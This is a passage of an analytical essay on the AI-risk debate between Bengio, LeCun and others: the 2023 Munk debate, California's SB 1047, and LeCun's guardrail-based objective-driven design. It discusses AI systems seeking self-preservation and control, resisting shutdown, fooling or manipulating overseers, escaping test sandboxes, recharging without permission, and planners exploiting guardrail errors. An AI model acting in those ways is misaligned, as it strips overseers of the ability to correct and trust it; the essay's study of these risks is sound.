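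A year later he said AI still lacked a way to combine strong planning with broad knowledge. AlphaGo could plan better than people, but only in a game whose rules its programmers had supplied. GPT-4 had broad knowledge and fluent language but planned badly. A breakthrough might be near or decades away, and since most researchers, including him, had failed to foresee ChatGPT, he saw no basis for confidence that the breakthrough was far off.

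Bengio had also reversed his 2016 view of self-improvement. He now argued that an AI would only need to match the best human AI researchers, because its owner could then run hundreds of thousands of copies at once. Progress from human-level to superhuman AI might take only months. LeCun had told The Hub that there would be no such event, and that people would build gradually smarter systems and test them in isolation. Bengio's case for starting early doesn't depend on who is right, because it assumes only that laws take longer to write than AI takes to improve. His estimate of months is more speculative, because the copies would achieve much less if they had to wait for the same computers to run their experiments.

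### LeCun's response

By the autumn of 2023, Bengio and Hinton were publicly arguing with LeCun and Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher. VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* contrasted the dispute with the optimism they had publicly shared since deep learning took off in 2012.

LeCun's position had hardly changed since his 2019 exchange with Russell. In a post that a commenter quotes under *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, he called it "preposterous" to think that intelligent systems would inevitably want to take over or would destroy humanity through negligence, and wrote that they "would have to be specifically designed to do so". This does not address Bengio's point that engineers design only how a system learns.

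LeCun's newer complaint was political. According to DailyAI, he wrote on 29 October 2023 that Bengio and Hinton were "giving ammunition" to companies lobbying for a ban on open AI research. He warned that if regulation ended open-source AI, a few firms on the American West Coast and in China would control everything people see and read online.

Bengio had worried about concentrated power since at least 2018, so LeCun was appealing to a fear they shared. In the 2024 essay, Bengio agreed that releasing models openly probably did more good than harm for the time being, but pointed out that developers can't fix a released model when someone discovers a dangerous flaw. He also doubted openness would spread power very far, since few organisations could afford to train the most advanced systems. He preferred to make those organisations share control with outsiders, including civil society, and to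 give trusted researchers supervised access to the code. That would limit what the owners could do with their models but would not give anyone else a model to use or adapt, which was much of what LeCun wanted from open source.

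## What did each side answer at the 2023 Munk debate?

LeCun and Bengio debated in person at the Munk Debates in Toronto on 22 June 2023, four months before LeCun accused Bengio of giving lobbyists ammunition. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had helped lead a public call for a pause in AI development earlier that year. LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute.

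Each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement, followed by a short rebuttal. All four then argued freely for about 40 minutes before their closing statements. Karl von Wendt, who admits to being "heavily biased" in favour of the motion, describes this format in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023).

The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four speakers before the debate, as Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* confirms, and The Hub published the transcripts. They are the best written source for quotations, but they record what the speakers planned to argue, not how they answered one another. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-generated summary of the recording, covers the exchanges on stage. It sometimes calls LeCun "John", so it is only a rough guide to who made which point.

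### Tegmark's three routes

Tegmark told The Hub that AI could wipe people out in three ways. A rogue system might pursue a goal that doesn't match human goals and kill people as a by-product, much as loggers have driven rainforest species extinct while trying to make money. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible might use an obedient system to do it. Or AI might outcompete people. If it does every job better, companies with AI chief executives will beat companies with human ones, and the same will happen with armies and governments, leaving people with no control over events and no economic value.

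He thought being outcompeted was the most obvious danger and the least discussed. It requires no instrumental subgoals, since every machine involved may be doing exactly what its owner asks. LeCun's assurance that machines will be subservient doesn't rule out this danger, because an obedient AI chief executive can still put a competitor out of business. Mitchell gave a more relevant reply, telling Griffiths that people are such a big part of what AI is that it won't soon be capable or autonomous enough to replace everything they do. But the motion set no deadline, so her reply would defeat the motion only if the danger were remote enough to ignore.

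In MLST's podcast *Munk Debate on AI commentary*, Tim Scarfe and David Foster objected to Tegmark's claim that AI has an unparalleled "blast radius" and complained that he never gave a credible mechanism by which it would lead to extinction. The second complaint is fair for the competition route, where Tegmark explained how people might lose control but said little about how they would then die. He told Griffiths only that it was "pretty obvious" this could end badly.

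Bengio thought that once many people could easily get AI smarter than themselves, somebody would almost certainly give it instructions that could lead to a catastrophe, out of malice or misunderstanding. He wanted the audience to remember this simpler point more than the details of how a catastrophe might happen.

### Why would a machine want control?

Griffiths asked Bengio how an AI without human intentions could harm anyone. Bengio answered that self-preservation is a very useful subgoal for almost any goal, because "you need to survive 'til then". To survive and achieve its goal, the AI may also need to control its environment, including people, so it might try to please or fool them. He added that it is very hard to ask a machine for what one really intends, so its goal will probably be slightly wrong.

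This extends Russell's coffee argument from staying switched on to controlling the surroundings. That doesn't always follow, since guarding an off switch requires far less than controlling a household, but it is more plausible when a system has a long task and many people can interrupt it. He told Griffiths that these were scenarios "we don't fully understand", and asked only that people study them instead of denying them.

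LeCun, interviewed separately, returned to his 2019 argument that evolution gave some species a desire to dominate and that machines need not have one. In a newer example, he said that the smartest people are not generally the ones who want to be leaders, and that international politics offers plenty of evidence of this. He concluded that people would build machines "to be subservient to us", with no desire to dominate.

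LeCun's remark about politicians is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence produces ambition, but Bengio's argument is about what would help an agent achieve a goal it already has. A scientist with no wish to run a country still locks the laboratory, applies for grants and fights a decision to close the project. These are all instrumental actions that ambition doesn't explain. LeCun's example suggests that an intelligent agent can pursue its goals without ruling anyone, which counts against the inference from seeking survival to seeking control, but it doesn't address the claim that the agent will resist being stopped.

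Subservience is a stronger answer, because a machine whose overriding objective was to obey people would have no reason to fight them. But somebody would have to specify or train that obedience correctly, and as Bengio pointed out, it is hard to tell a machine what one intends. LeCun told Griffiths that he had a potential solution, the objective-driven design he also presented on stage, but that nobody had built it and "we don't know if it works". A few sentences later he said he wasn't worried because he had a solution.

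### How turbojets became safe

LeCun's main message to the audience was that AI safety is "just another engineering problem", like making turbojets safe. He expected the project to be arduous, and pointed out that people can fly with complete peace of mind because engineers put enormous resources into making jet engines reliable.

Engineers achieve this kind of reliability partly by breaking things in tests. If a design flaw makes an engine fail in 1 per cent of test runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 300 runs is about 95 per cent. With each failure, the engineers lose an engine but learn what to fix. The method works because they can accept these losses and because an engine behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

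LeCun thought AI developers could work similarly, by testing gradually smarter systems in isolation, where people can turn them off. According to Video Highlight, he would start with a system at the level of a mouse and check that it behaves properly before moving on. Tegmark disagreed, arguing that gradual refinement suits less powerful technologies but not one whose failure could end civilisation.

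The gradual approach would probably catch many faults early, since a bad objective can show up in a weak system. But a machine as smart as a mouse cannot outwit its keepers, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how a machine that could would behave. Developers also cannot assume that the more capable machine will behave the same way during a test as outside it. Erez Firt, an AI researcher in the humanities at the University of Haifa, raised this problem in Ynetnews' *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'* and listed systems that escape a supposedly safe test environment by manipulating the people overseeing them. Three hundred clean tests would then be much weaker evidence of safety for an AI system than for an engine.

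Firt also pointed out that people have always tried to build things safely and have often failed, as at Chernobyl. He quoted LeCun as repeating on stage that if AI systems are not safe, "we won't build them in the first place". That promise fits badly with LeCun's remark to Griffiths that chatbots such as ChatGPT are "intrinsically unsafe". LeCun was not worried about them, because he thought that making them bigger would never produce human-level intelligence and that developers would replace them with something more controllable. Several companies were nevertheless trying to reach human-level intelligence by making them bigger. So LeCun was relying more on his forecast that they would fail than on developers' refusal to build an unsafe system.

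The aircraft comparison can also support laws that LeCun opposed. In August 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argued in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that aeroplanes became remarkably safe through deliberate effort by governments as well as industry, and that the results were horrific when regulators let Boeing regulate itself. Safety may still be an engineering problem, but their argument suggests that engineers solved it for aircraft under government oversight.

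### Would a superintelligence know what people meant?

Mitchell objected to a different part of the argument. According to Video Highlight, she called it a fallacy to imagine a machine that is smarter than people in every respect but lacks common sense. She argued that a system asked to fix climate change would understand why people want it fixed, and would know that they don't want it to kill everyone. She had used this argument against Russell in an earlier Munk podcast. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* describes her as arguing that a machine that failed to understand incomplete instructions would not deserve to be called truly intelligent.

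This is a good answer to stories about a machine that takes its instructions too literally. But the coffee robot may understand that its owner loves the flowerbed and have no reason to go around it, if its score counts only minutes and spills. Similarly, people who choose diet cola may know that a taste for sweetness evolved because sugar supplied energy, and still want the taste without the energy. One commenter under von Wendt's account thought Bengio and Tegmark should have said on stage that an AI would understand what people intended and just not care.

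Mitchell's argument works if the machine's objective is to do what people mean, because better understanding then makes the machine safer. Russell hoped to achieve roughly this with machines that learn human preferences. But Mitchell's reply assumes that designers have given the machine this objective, and Bengio argued that this is hard to do. The machine could also be dangerous whether or not people call it "intelligent".

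Mitchell also argued that the systems of 2023 had no agency or desires. She told Griffiths that people project goals onto anything that talks to them, and that the press encourages them. Her example was a report that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to the worker. She looked into the episode and found that GPT-4 couldn't access the web, and that a person had guided it with prompts, suggested using a worker from the website TaskRabbit, and typed everything in.

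That usefully corrected a story that made GPT-4 look far more independent than it was. It is less effective as a reply to Bengio, who agreed that GPT-4 was not dangerous by itself and was talking about future systems. His argument requires only a machine that picks actions to reach a goal, not one with desires, and developers were already trying to turn chatbots into such machines with programs such as Auto-GPT.

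Mitchell found only the malicious-user scenario plausible, and she doubted that even this was existential. She argued that the complexity of societies, institutions and technologies protects them from sudden shocks. On stage she added that terrorists can already find instructions for weapons online without AI. Whether this protection would be enough depends on how much AI helps the attacker, and she and Tegmark disagreed about how much it would. Tegmark told Griffiths that AI would become the fastest way to discover any other technology, including a new biological weapon.

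### No risk, or a risk to solve?

In much of the debate, the two sides meant different things by "threat". LeCun thought the risk negligible because engineers would deal with it. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit the risk so that somebody would deal with it. *Munk Debate on AI* (2025), a post sympathetic to LeCun's gradual approach, quotes Bengio telling him that he had been proposing solutions to the safety problem, "which means that there is a problem that needs to be fixed".

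Two people could agree about AI and still disagree about the motion. Suppose, using made-up figures, that both believe the chance of disaster is 20 per cent if nobody works on safety and 0.1 per cent if a serious effort succeeds. One expects the effort to succeed, reports 0.1 per cent and votes against. The other gives it an even chance, reports about 10 per cent and votes for. The useful question is then how likely the effort is to succeed, and whether it will happen if experts tell the public not to worry. LeCun offered the history of engineering as evidence. Bengio pointed to climate change, where decades of warning produced too little action.

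The motion also didn't specify how large a risk counts as a threat. *Munk Debate on AI* quotes Tegmark as saying that his side was "just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", while LeCun called it negligible. Somebody who puts the risk at one in a million could agree with both. In von Wendt's table of positions, however, Tegmark puts the risk above 10 per cent, while LeCun thinks it is as small as the risk of an asteroid wiping people out. Von Wendt comments that Tegmark put the asteroid risk at one in 100 million, so the two estimates would differ by a factor of at least ten million.

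The same table originally gave Bengio's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe as 10 to 50 per cent, which he corrected in the comments. The figure was an estimate of the chance of superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands he asked for among reinforcement-learning researchers at a workshop, most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety. Superhuman AI could arrive without causing a catastrophe, so the chance that it causes one is lower than the chance that it arrives. If it had a 30 per cent chance of arriving and a 10 per cent chance of then causing a catastrophe, the risk from that route would be 3 per cent.

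The speakers also kept changing the subject to timing. Mitchell thought superhuman AI was too far off to take seriously, but LeCun considered it possible and was trying to build it. Bengio told Griffiths that LeCun was one of the experts who thought machines smarter than people could come in just a few years. So the two opponents of the motion disagreed about one of its main premises. A listener could reject the motion for either person's reason, but Mitchell's doubts about timing did not support LeCun's claim that such machines would be controllable.

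Mitchell closed by warning that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as disinformation and bias. Attention to extinction is wasted if the risk is negligible, but the debate was about whether it is, and people can worry about present and future dangers at the same time.

Each side also wanted the other to carry the burden of proof. Tegmark compared AI with medicine, where a company must persuade a regulator that a new drug is safe before selling it. Mitchell compared calls to restrict AI with calls to halt vaccines over unfounded speculation about their risks. Her comparison supports Tegmark's position better than her own, since vaccines go through the kind of approval he wanted for AI. Critics of an approved vaccine need evidence because its maker has already supplied some. But no trial can measure the chance of extinction the way a drug trial measures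 side effects in volunteers, so a regulator that demanded the same standard of proof from AI developers might never approve anything.

### Who won?

Before the speeches, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. The phone voting system failed for the second vote, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands. He couldn't see a clear majority and treated the result as a draw for the time being. Munk Debates then emailed a ballot to everyone who had bought a ticket.

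| Vote | For the motion | Against |
|---|---|---|
| In the hall, before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| First result reported afterwards | 61% | 39% |
| Later tally of the emailed ballots | 64% | 36% |

LeCun and Mitchell officially won by moving the audience three points. But von Wendt noted that nobody outside the organisation knew how many people had returned the ballot. Uneven response rates could explain the whole swing. Suppose 1,000 people were in the hall and none changed their minds. If 70 per cent of the 670 supporters and 80 per cent of the 330 opponents replied, the result would be 469 votes to 264, or 64 per cent to 36.

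The swing doesn't show how many people the speakers persuaded, either. If 15 people in every 100 had turned against the motion and 12 had turned in favour, 27 would have changed their opinions, but the totals would have moved by only three points. Munk Debates (2023) may therefore have been wrong to announce that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions.

Von Wendt, who had expected an easy win for Bengio and Tegmark, suspected the audience had shifted further than the ballots showed. He counted the raised hands of the people behind the stage and found almost a tie. He speculated that Mitchell's flat dismissal of the danger had made LeCun look moderate, since he at least granted that superhuman AI was possible and powerful. Von Wendt may be right, but the people in a few rows are a poor sample of the audience. The ballots show that most people who replied still saw an existential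 threat, but they can't show which side had the better arguments.

### From the stage to open models and the law

LeCun told the debate audience that AI systems should be open, like Wikipedia, and openness became the main practical disagreement. In the Facebook exchange of October 2023, Bengio compared releasing powerful AI for anyone to download and alter to giving away dangerous weapons. According to VentureBeat, LeCun rejected the comparison because people design AI to enhance human intelligence, not to do harm. He also denied that AI safety was underfunded and wanted researchers to design safe systems instead of imagining catastrophes. Bengio accepted that nobody could reduce the risk to zero but thought that restricting access would limit the harm. In Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (early November 2023), Bengio complained about LeCun's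 assurances, saying that "he doesn't know".

In 2024 LeCun and Bengio took opposite sides on SB 1047, a Californian bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), an article that favours the bill, developers would have had to give "reasonable assurance" that such a model would not cause a catastrophe, meaning a mass-casualty event or at least $500 million in damage. They would also have needed a way to shut the model down. In June LeCun asked whether the bill would end California's technology industry. He argued that without open models there would be no AI start-ups and no academic research on large models, although "Meta will be fine".

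Bengio defended the bill in an August 2024 opinion piece for Fortune, which the office of the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, helped to arrange. He called the bill a bare minimum and wrote that companies should not "grade their own homework". In reply to worries about open models, he said developers had to be able to shut down only the models under their control, not copies that others had downloaded. He and other supporters also stressed that the $100 million threshold spared start-ups. That doesn't fully answer LeCun, because a start-up that trains nothing expensive may still depend on a large model that Meta gives away, and would suffer if the bill made Meta stop. Bengio acknowledged that compliance would not be trivial for developers of much more advanced open models.

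By September 2024, the dispute was again about how fast AI would advance. VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown* reported that LeCun accused many of the bill's supporters of having a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed their inexperience and said they wildly overestimated how fast their employers could make progress. He was responding to a letter signed by more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies and endorsed by Hinton. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (Brice, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, 2024). On 29 September 2025, he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, a transparency law for the most advanced models (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

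## How would LeCun build guardrails into a machine that plans?

Before the Munk debate, LeCun mentioned a potential solution, a design he calls *objective-driven AI*. Such a machine predicts the results of its possible actions, then searches for a plan that achieves a human-given goal without breaking certain rules. He set out the architecture in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper about how machines might learn and plan as well as animals do. He gave safety only a few sentences there, but later made the same design his main answer to people who worry about control. According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post about a 2023 talk, he framed the design as a response to the question "How to solve the alignment problem?"

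### From seeing to acting

When the machine has time to plan, it repeats the same cycle. For the coffee robot, the cycle would run like this:

1. The perception module turns camera images into a compact description of the present: the cup is on the counter and there are guests in the hall.
2. A module called the actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as picking up the cup and walking through the hall.
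3. The world model predicts the state of the world after each action.
4. The cost module gives each predicted state a number, which is higher for worse states, and adds the numbers up.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and the robot predicts and scores again until it stops finding improvements.
6. The robot carries out the first action or two, looks again and makes a new plan.
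7. It stores the states and their costs, so that it can learn from them.

Engineers call this model-predictive control and have used versions of it for decades, but LeCun wants the machine to learn its world model, mostly by observation, and part of its cost function.

LeCun thinks such machines would be safer than agents built on large language models. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous". He exaggerates the contrast a little, since he acknowledged in his conversation with Manyika that some systems built on language models generate many candidate answers and pick the best one.

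His better point is that an objective-driven machine would check each plan against its guardrails just before acting, however unfamiliar the situation. By contrast, developers train a language model on the questions they expect, and he told Manyika that there is always a long tail of prompts the training didn't cover. A reader's comment under Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes his slogan for the objective-driven approach, that AI should be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

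### Fixed costs and learned ones

The cost module has two parts, and the machine tries to minimize the sum of their outputs. Designers write the *intrinsic cost* by hand, and it scores how bad a state is at that moment. The *critic* is a neural network that learns to predict how much intrinsic cost will follow later. Suppose the coffee robot plans only ten minutes ahead, and a flat battery has an intrinsic cost of 50. Leaving the kitchen on a low charge adds no intrinsic cost to the plan, because the battery will last ten minutes. If the critic has learned that half of such trips end with a flat battery an hour later, it adds 25 to the plan's cost.

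Each part is a weighted sum of simpler terms. LeCun suggested intrinsic costs for electrical danger, low energy reserves and wielding dangerous tools. Other terms would make the robot find human company and joy rewarding and human pain unpleasant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also includes a guardrail among the intrinsic costs, a term for violating hard-coded behavioural constraints.

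LeCun's list for a robot includes "pain", "hunger" and "instinctive fears", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement to the BBC that nobody would build robots with drives such as hunger or self-preservation. Including them is sensible, since a robot should avoid overheating and running out of power. But they reward the robot directly for keeping itself in working order, so its self-preservation would no longer be purely instrumental.

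LeCun also wrote that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, "not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)", to prevent the machine from drifting towards bad behaviour. This would help against wireheading, because the robot could not rewrite its own score. But in 2019 his main reassurance was that people could add new terms whenever a machine misbehaved. The two positions are compatible if designers can replace the intrinsic cost module between versions but nothing can alter it while the machine is running. A robot that plans beyond the replacement date would still have a reason to prevent the change, the one Bostrom described.

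### A rule or a price?

For a plan of ten actions, a₁ to a₁₀, that lead to predicted states s₁ to s₁₀, the planner's problem is to:

choose a₁, …, a₁₀ to minimise Task(s₁, …, s₁₀), subject to Guardrail(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every state sₜ.

"Guardrail" measures how badly a state breaks a rule, and is zero or less if the state doesn't break it. The constraint is hard, so it rules out any plan that breaks the rule. With a penalty, the planner would instead minimise Task + w × (total violation), so it would still break the rule if doing so lowered Task by more than the weighted violation added.

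LeCun has described guardrails both as costs and as constraints. In his 2022 paper, the intrinsic cost is a weighted sum, so a large enough reduction elsewhere can outweigh any term in it. In *World Models*, the slides for his Brown lecture, LeCun (2026) wrote that the machine accomplishes its task "subject to safety guardrails", which implies constraints. But his diagrams show "Guardrail Costs" alongside a "Task Cost".

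Costs have an engineering advantage over strict rules because the planner can improve a plan by making small changes that lower the total. A rule that switches abruptly from allowed to forbidden gives it no slope to follow. Engineers can use a cost that climbs very steeply near the limit, or keep raising w until the best plan obeys the rule. LeCun may have something like this in mind, in which case his penalties would behave almost like constraints.

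The guardrails also depend on how their weights are set. LeCun gave this job to the configurator, a module that adjusts the machine for each task. Even if nobody can alter the code that detects a collision, cutting the collision penalty's weight from 1 to 0.1 would reduce the penalty from 30 minutes to three. LeCun warned that complex adjustments to the intrinsic cost might make the guardrail terms hard to control, and preferred to give the configurator more freedom over the critic. But he also called the configurator the "most mysterious" part of his proposal, and left open how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals.

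A hard constraint also causes problems when predictions are uncertain. If the coffee robot may not accept any chance of scalding a guest, it can't leave the kitchen, so the designer has to set a limit, such as a risk of 1 in 1,000 per trip. A robot that made ten trips a day at that limit would scald someone about every 100 days. It would also have no reason to reduce a risk already within the limit. With a penalty of 30 minutes per scalding, by contrast, halving that 1 in 1,000 risk would cut the expected penalty by 0.9 seconds, so the robot would make a half-second detour to do it. A careful designer would probably use both a limit and a penalty.

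Neither protects anyone when the machine acts without planning. Because planning is slow, LeCun also described a reactive mode that goes straight from perception to action, bypassing both the world model and the cost. The machine can train this mode to imitate its own plans, much as a learner driver's deliberate movements become automatic. A robot that had learned to cross an empty hall this way might repeat the movement when a child was sitting there. Running one step of the world model before each habitual action would catch obvious cases like this.

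### Checking results instead of actions

The design improves on the safeguard terms of 2019. Mallah had complained that there were too many caveats to list. A penalty for disabling the owner, for example, would not stop the robot from locking the kitchen door. A guardrail on predicted states can instead refer to a result, such as "the owner can reach the off switch". It would reject plans to lock the door or hide the remote control, even if the designer had thought of neither, because the world model would predict that the owner could not reach the switch.

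It would not catch everything. If the robot tramples the flowerbed and hides the damage, the owner can reach the switch but sees no reason to use it.

The guardrail also depends on which details the world model leaves out. LeCun favours a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which discards details that are irrelevant or impossible to predict. In the hierarchical version, levels that predict further ahead keep fewer details. In his example of a trip from New York to Paris, the top level covers getting to the airport, and lower levels cover hailing a taxi and avoiding obstacles. He puts guardrails at more than one level, which is sensible because a plan whose smallest step is a taxi ride doesn't include pedestrians. But a guardrail can only use details that the model has learned to keep, and designers may not know in advance which ones it will need.

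LeCun's view of curiosity also conflicts with guardrails. He told Manyika that a machine should estimate how reliable its predictions are, and that if it is unsure what an action will do, it should take the action and correct its model. He compared this to babies learning about gravity by throwing toys from a highchair. But guardrails are least reliable for those actions, so a safe machine would often have to avoid them. LeCun presumably means harmless experiments, which the machine would have to recognise as harmless before trying them.

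### Submission and empathy

In August 2025 LeCun named the two guardrails he considered most important, in reply to a proposal from Hinton. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported that Hinton wanted developers to give AI "maternal instincts" to counter its tendency to seek more control. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reported that he thought trying to keep machines permanently subservient wouldn't work. He hoped people could instead guide a superintelligence as a baby guides its mother, who is far more intelligent than the baby but cares about it.

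LeCun called this a simplified version of what he had been saying for years. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"* quotes his LinkedIn post, in which he recommended hardwiring machines to act only "towards completing objectives we give them", and only within guardrails. His two main guardrails were submission to humans and empathy. He said machines would also need many simpler ones, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near them, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

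LeCun compared these guardrails to instincts. Evolution gave animals a drive to care for their young, and as a side effect, people also protect cute creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat. The comparison is consistent with his 2019 view that machines have no instincts of their own, because designers would supply them. But it is not entirely reassuring, since many people who feel protective of cute animals still eat some young ones, such as lambs.

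LeCun and Hinton also agreed less than LeCun suggested. Hinton had rejected permanent subservience, while LeCun made submission one of his two main guardrails. A mother who cares about her baby doesn't submit to it, and she will take away the scissors even if it objects. Submission and empathy can also conflict. If the owner orders the coffee robot to block a neighbour's door, submission requires it to obey and empathy requires it to refuse. If both are hard constraints, no plan satisfies them, so the designer has to decide in advance which one takes priority.

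### What code produces empathy?

In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on controlling brain-like AI, had already asked how anyone would write such guardrails. He shared many of LeCun's assumptions about future AI and thought the architecture might lead to controllable machines, but only if somebody first worked out what code to put in the intrinsic cost.

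Byrnes argued that some of the terms LeCun had suggested would make machines harder to control. A robot that has a cost for low battery charge and expects that people might not recharge it has a reason to sweet-talk them or find a way to recharge itself without permission. Pain and curiosity create similar incentives. A machine may need curiosity to work at all, and removing these terms wouldn't be enough anyway, because a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell leads to the same subgoals. Treating the machine well wouldn't be enough either. Byrnes pointed out that sociopaths also feel hunger and pain, but don't become kind because others are kind to them.

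LeCun could reply that empathy would outweigh the selfish terms, but he had described empathy in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how it would work. He imagined people watching video from the robot's cameras and rating each frame on questions such as whether nearby humans were happy, praising the robot or in pain. A neural network would learn to predict the ratings, and the designers would freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. The robot could get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they were delirious and grateful. Byrnes didn't claim the robot would necessarily do this, but he saw no strong reason to believe it wouldn't do something similar.

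The frozen network has to rate situations unlike any in its training videos, and the critic has to predict the costs of plans unlike any the robot has tried. Both will make mistakes, and because the planner searches for the lowest cost, it will tend to find plans whose cost they underestimate. In another of Byrnes's examples, a robot enjoys films of happy people because they trigger its empathy score, and then edits the films' textures to trigger it even more. LeCun's architecture could make such errors easier for the planner to find, since it can calculate which small changes to a plan will lower its cost. Researchers use a similar calculation to design images that fool image classifiers.

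One reader objected that the cost module would receive the world model's internal description of a scene, not the raw video. Byrnes replied that this might help the network generalise but could make labelling much harder, because people would have to rate descriptions they couldn't read. He also wondered how a frozen guardrail could still work if the world model kept changing its descriptions as it learned.

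Another reader suggested training extra networks to translate the descriptions into text, and interpreting "immutable" to mean that people change the module slowly and cautiously. This interpretation would reconcile LeCun's fixed module with his earlier promise that people could correct faulty objectives. The reader also thought the upper levels of the world model might have to stay much the same for five years at a time so that people could keep up. That would seriously handicap a company whose competitors updated their models every few months. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a longer and more hopeful reply from 2023, suggested changes to the architecture that might meet Byrnes's objections, instead of defending the design as it stood.

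LeCun's August 2025 post, as TechSpot and The Decoder report it, gives no method for computing empathy or submission, and neither do his 2026 slides. Byrnes's objection is weaker against the low-level rules, because a robot can measure the force on its arm directly and detecting a person within reach of a knife is an ordinary vision problem. Engineers can test such rules thousands of times and make the robot stop when its readings are uncertain.

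### Ten plans in a million

Even when a rule is easy to write, the planner's search magnifies small errors in the guardrail. Suppose the coffee robot considers a million plans, of which 10,000 would harm someone, and its guardrail misses one harmful plan in every 1,000. The guardrail blocks 9,990 harmful plans and lets ten through. If the robot chose at random from the remaining plans, it would pick a harmful one about once in 99,000 choices. But it chooses the plan with the best score, and a harmful plan may score well because it skips precautions. If one of the ten is the quickest way to deliver the coffee, the robot will pick it.

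The table shows what happens as the planner considers more plans, assuming that 1 per cent are harmful and the guardrail's mistakes are independent.

| Plans considered | Harmful plans | Average number that pass if the guardrail misses 1 in 1,000 | Chance that at least one passes | Miss rate needed to cut that chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% | 1 in a million |
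| 1 billion | 10 million | 10,000 | Almost 100% | 1 in a billion |

The same guardrail would look excellent in tests with the weakest planner but fail with a stronger one. LeCun plans to start with a machine as smart as a mouse and work up, so his guardrails would have to improve along with the planner. A guardrail that passes ten harmful plans is leaky in the sense LeCun used when discussing security in October 2026. Forlini had asked him about AI agents that had escaped from their test environments, and he said that the agents were doing what people had asked them to do, and that the "sandboxes" meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

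Real mistakes would be correlated. A guardrail that fails to recognise a child in a costume will pass every plan that involves knocking into that child, but engineers who discover the fault can fix all those cases at once. They could also make the robot prefer familiar plans to strange ones. Byrnes saw some promise in this, but warned that the obvious methods would severely impair the machine's ability to learn and invent.

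### What researchers have built

By late 2026, researchers had built and tested parts of the design. In his April lecture, LeCun presented several learned world models usable for planning, including DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel. V-JEPA 2 learned from a million hours of unlabelled video, and a version that takes actions into account can plan for a robot. The DINO-WM planner starts with the present state and a target state, predicts where different sequences of actions would lead, and searches for one that ends close to the target.

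That is a task cost without a guardrail. LeCun's diagrams of the full architecture include guardrails, but his diagram of the DINO planner doesn't. The lecture presented planning results but no experiment testing whether a guardrail stops a planner from doing harm. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a session in which LeCun called objective-driven systems safe by construction and again compared their risk to that of flying. But his case in the lecture rested on how the design should work, without the kind of test results that aircraft makers have for their safety systems.

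The world models are not yet dependable either. Tech Times reported in June 2026 that new papers from LeCun's circle showed that current models are brittle, which matters because a guardrail can only evaluate what the world model predicts. In July, French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reported his claim that V-JEPA models can flag physically impossible events in videos. That could help a machine detect an absurd prediction, but recognising that a cup can't float is much easier than recognising that a person doesn't want to be locked in.

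Researchers could start testing the guardrails before anyone builds a superintelligence. LeCun sees uses for world models in power plants and pharmaceutical factories, where engineers already know the safe limits for temperature and pressure. Researchers could give the same guardrail to planners that search a thousand, a million and a billion plans, and count how often a simulated plant exceeds its limits. If violations stayed rare as the search grew, LeCun would have evidence that his guardrails still work with a better planner.

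## What did they dispute in 2026 about giving AI goals?

In February 2026, LeCun and Bengio argued in public about whether an AI without goals could be useful, and whether goals make AI more or less dangerous. LeCun's machine pursues a goal by predicting what its actions will do. Bengio wants to build the predictor first, without the goal. His design, *Scientist AI*, estimates how likely a statement is to be true and explains why, without trying to achieve any outcome. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out this plan, which LawZero is now pursuing.

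### Weighing theories by the evidence

Scientist AI consists of a world model, which proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to give the probability of an answer. A theory gets more weight the better it predicts the data and the shorter it is. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting weight, so a theory that is ten bits longer starts with 1/1,024 of the weight.

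The machine doesn't then pick the best theory. It averages the predictions of all of them, in proportion to their weights. The 2025 paper describes this in words. In symbols, the probability of harm H from an action a, given data D and theories T₁, T₂ and so on, is:

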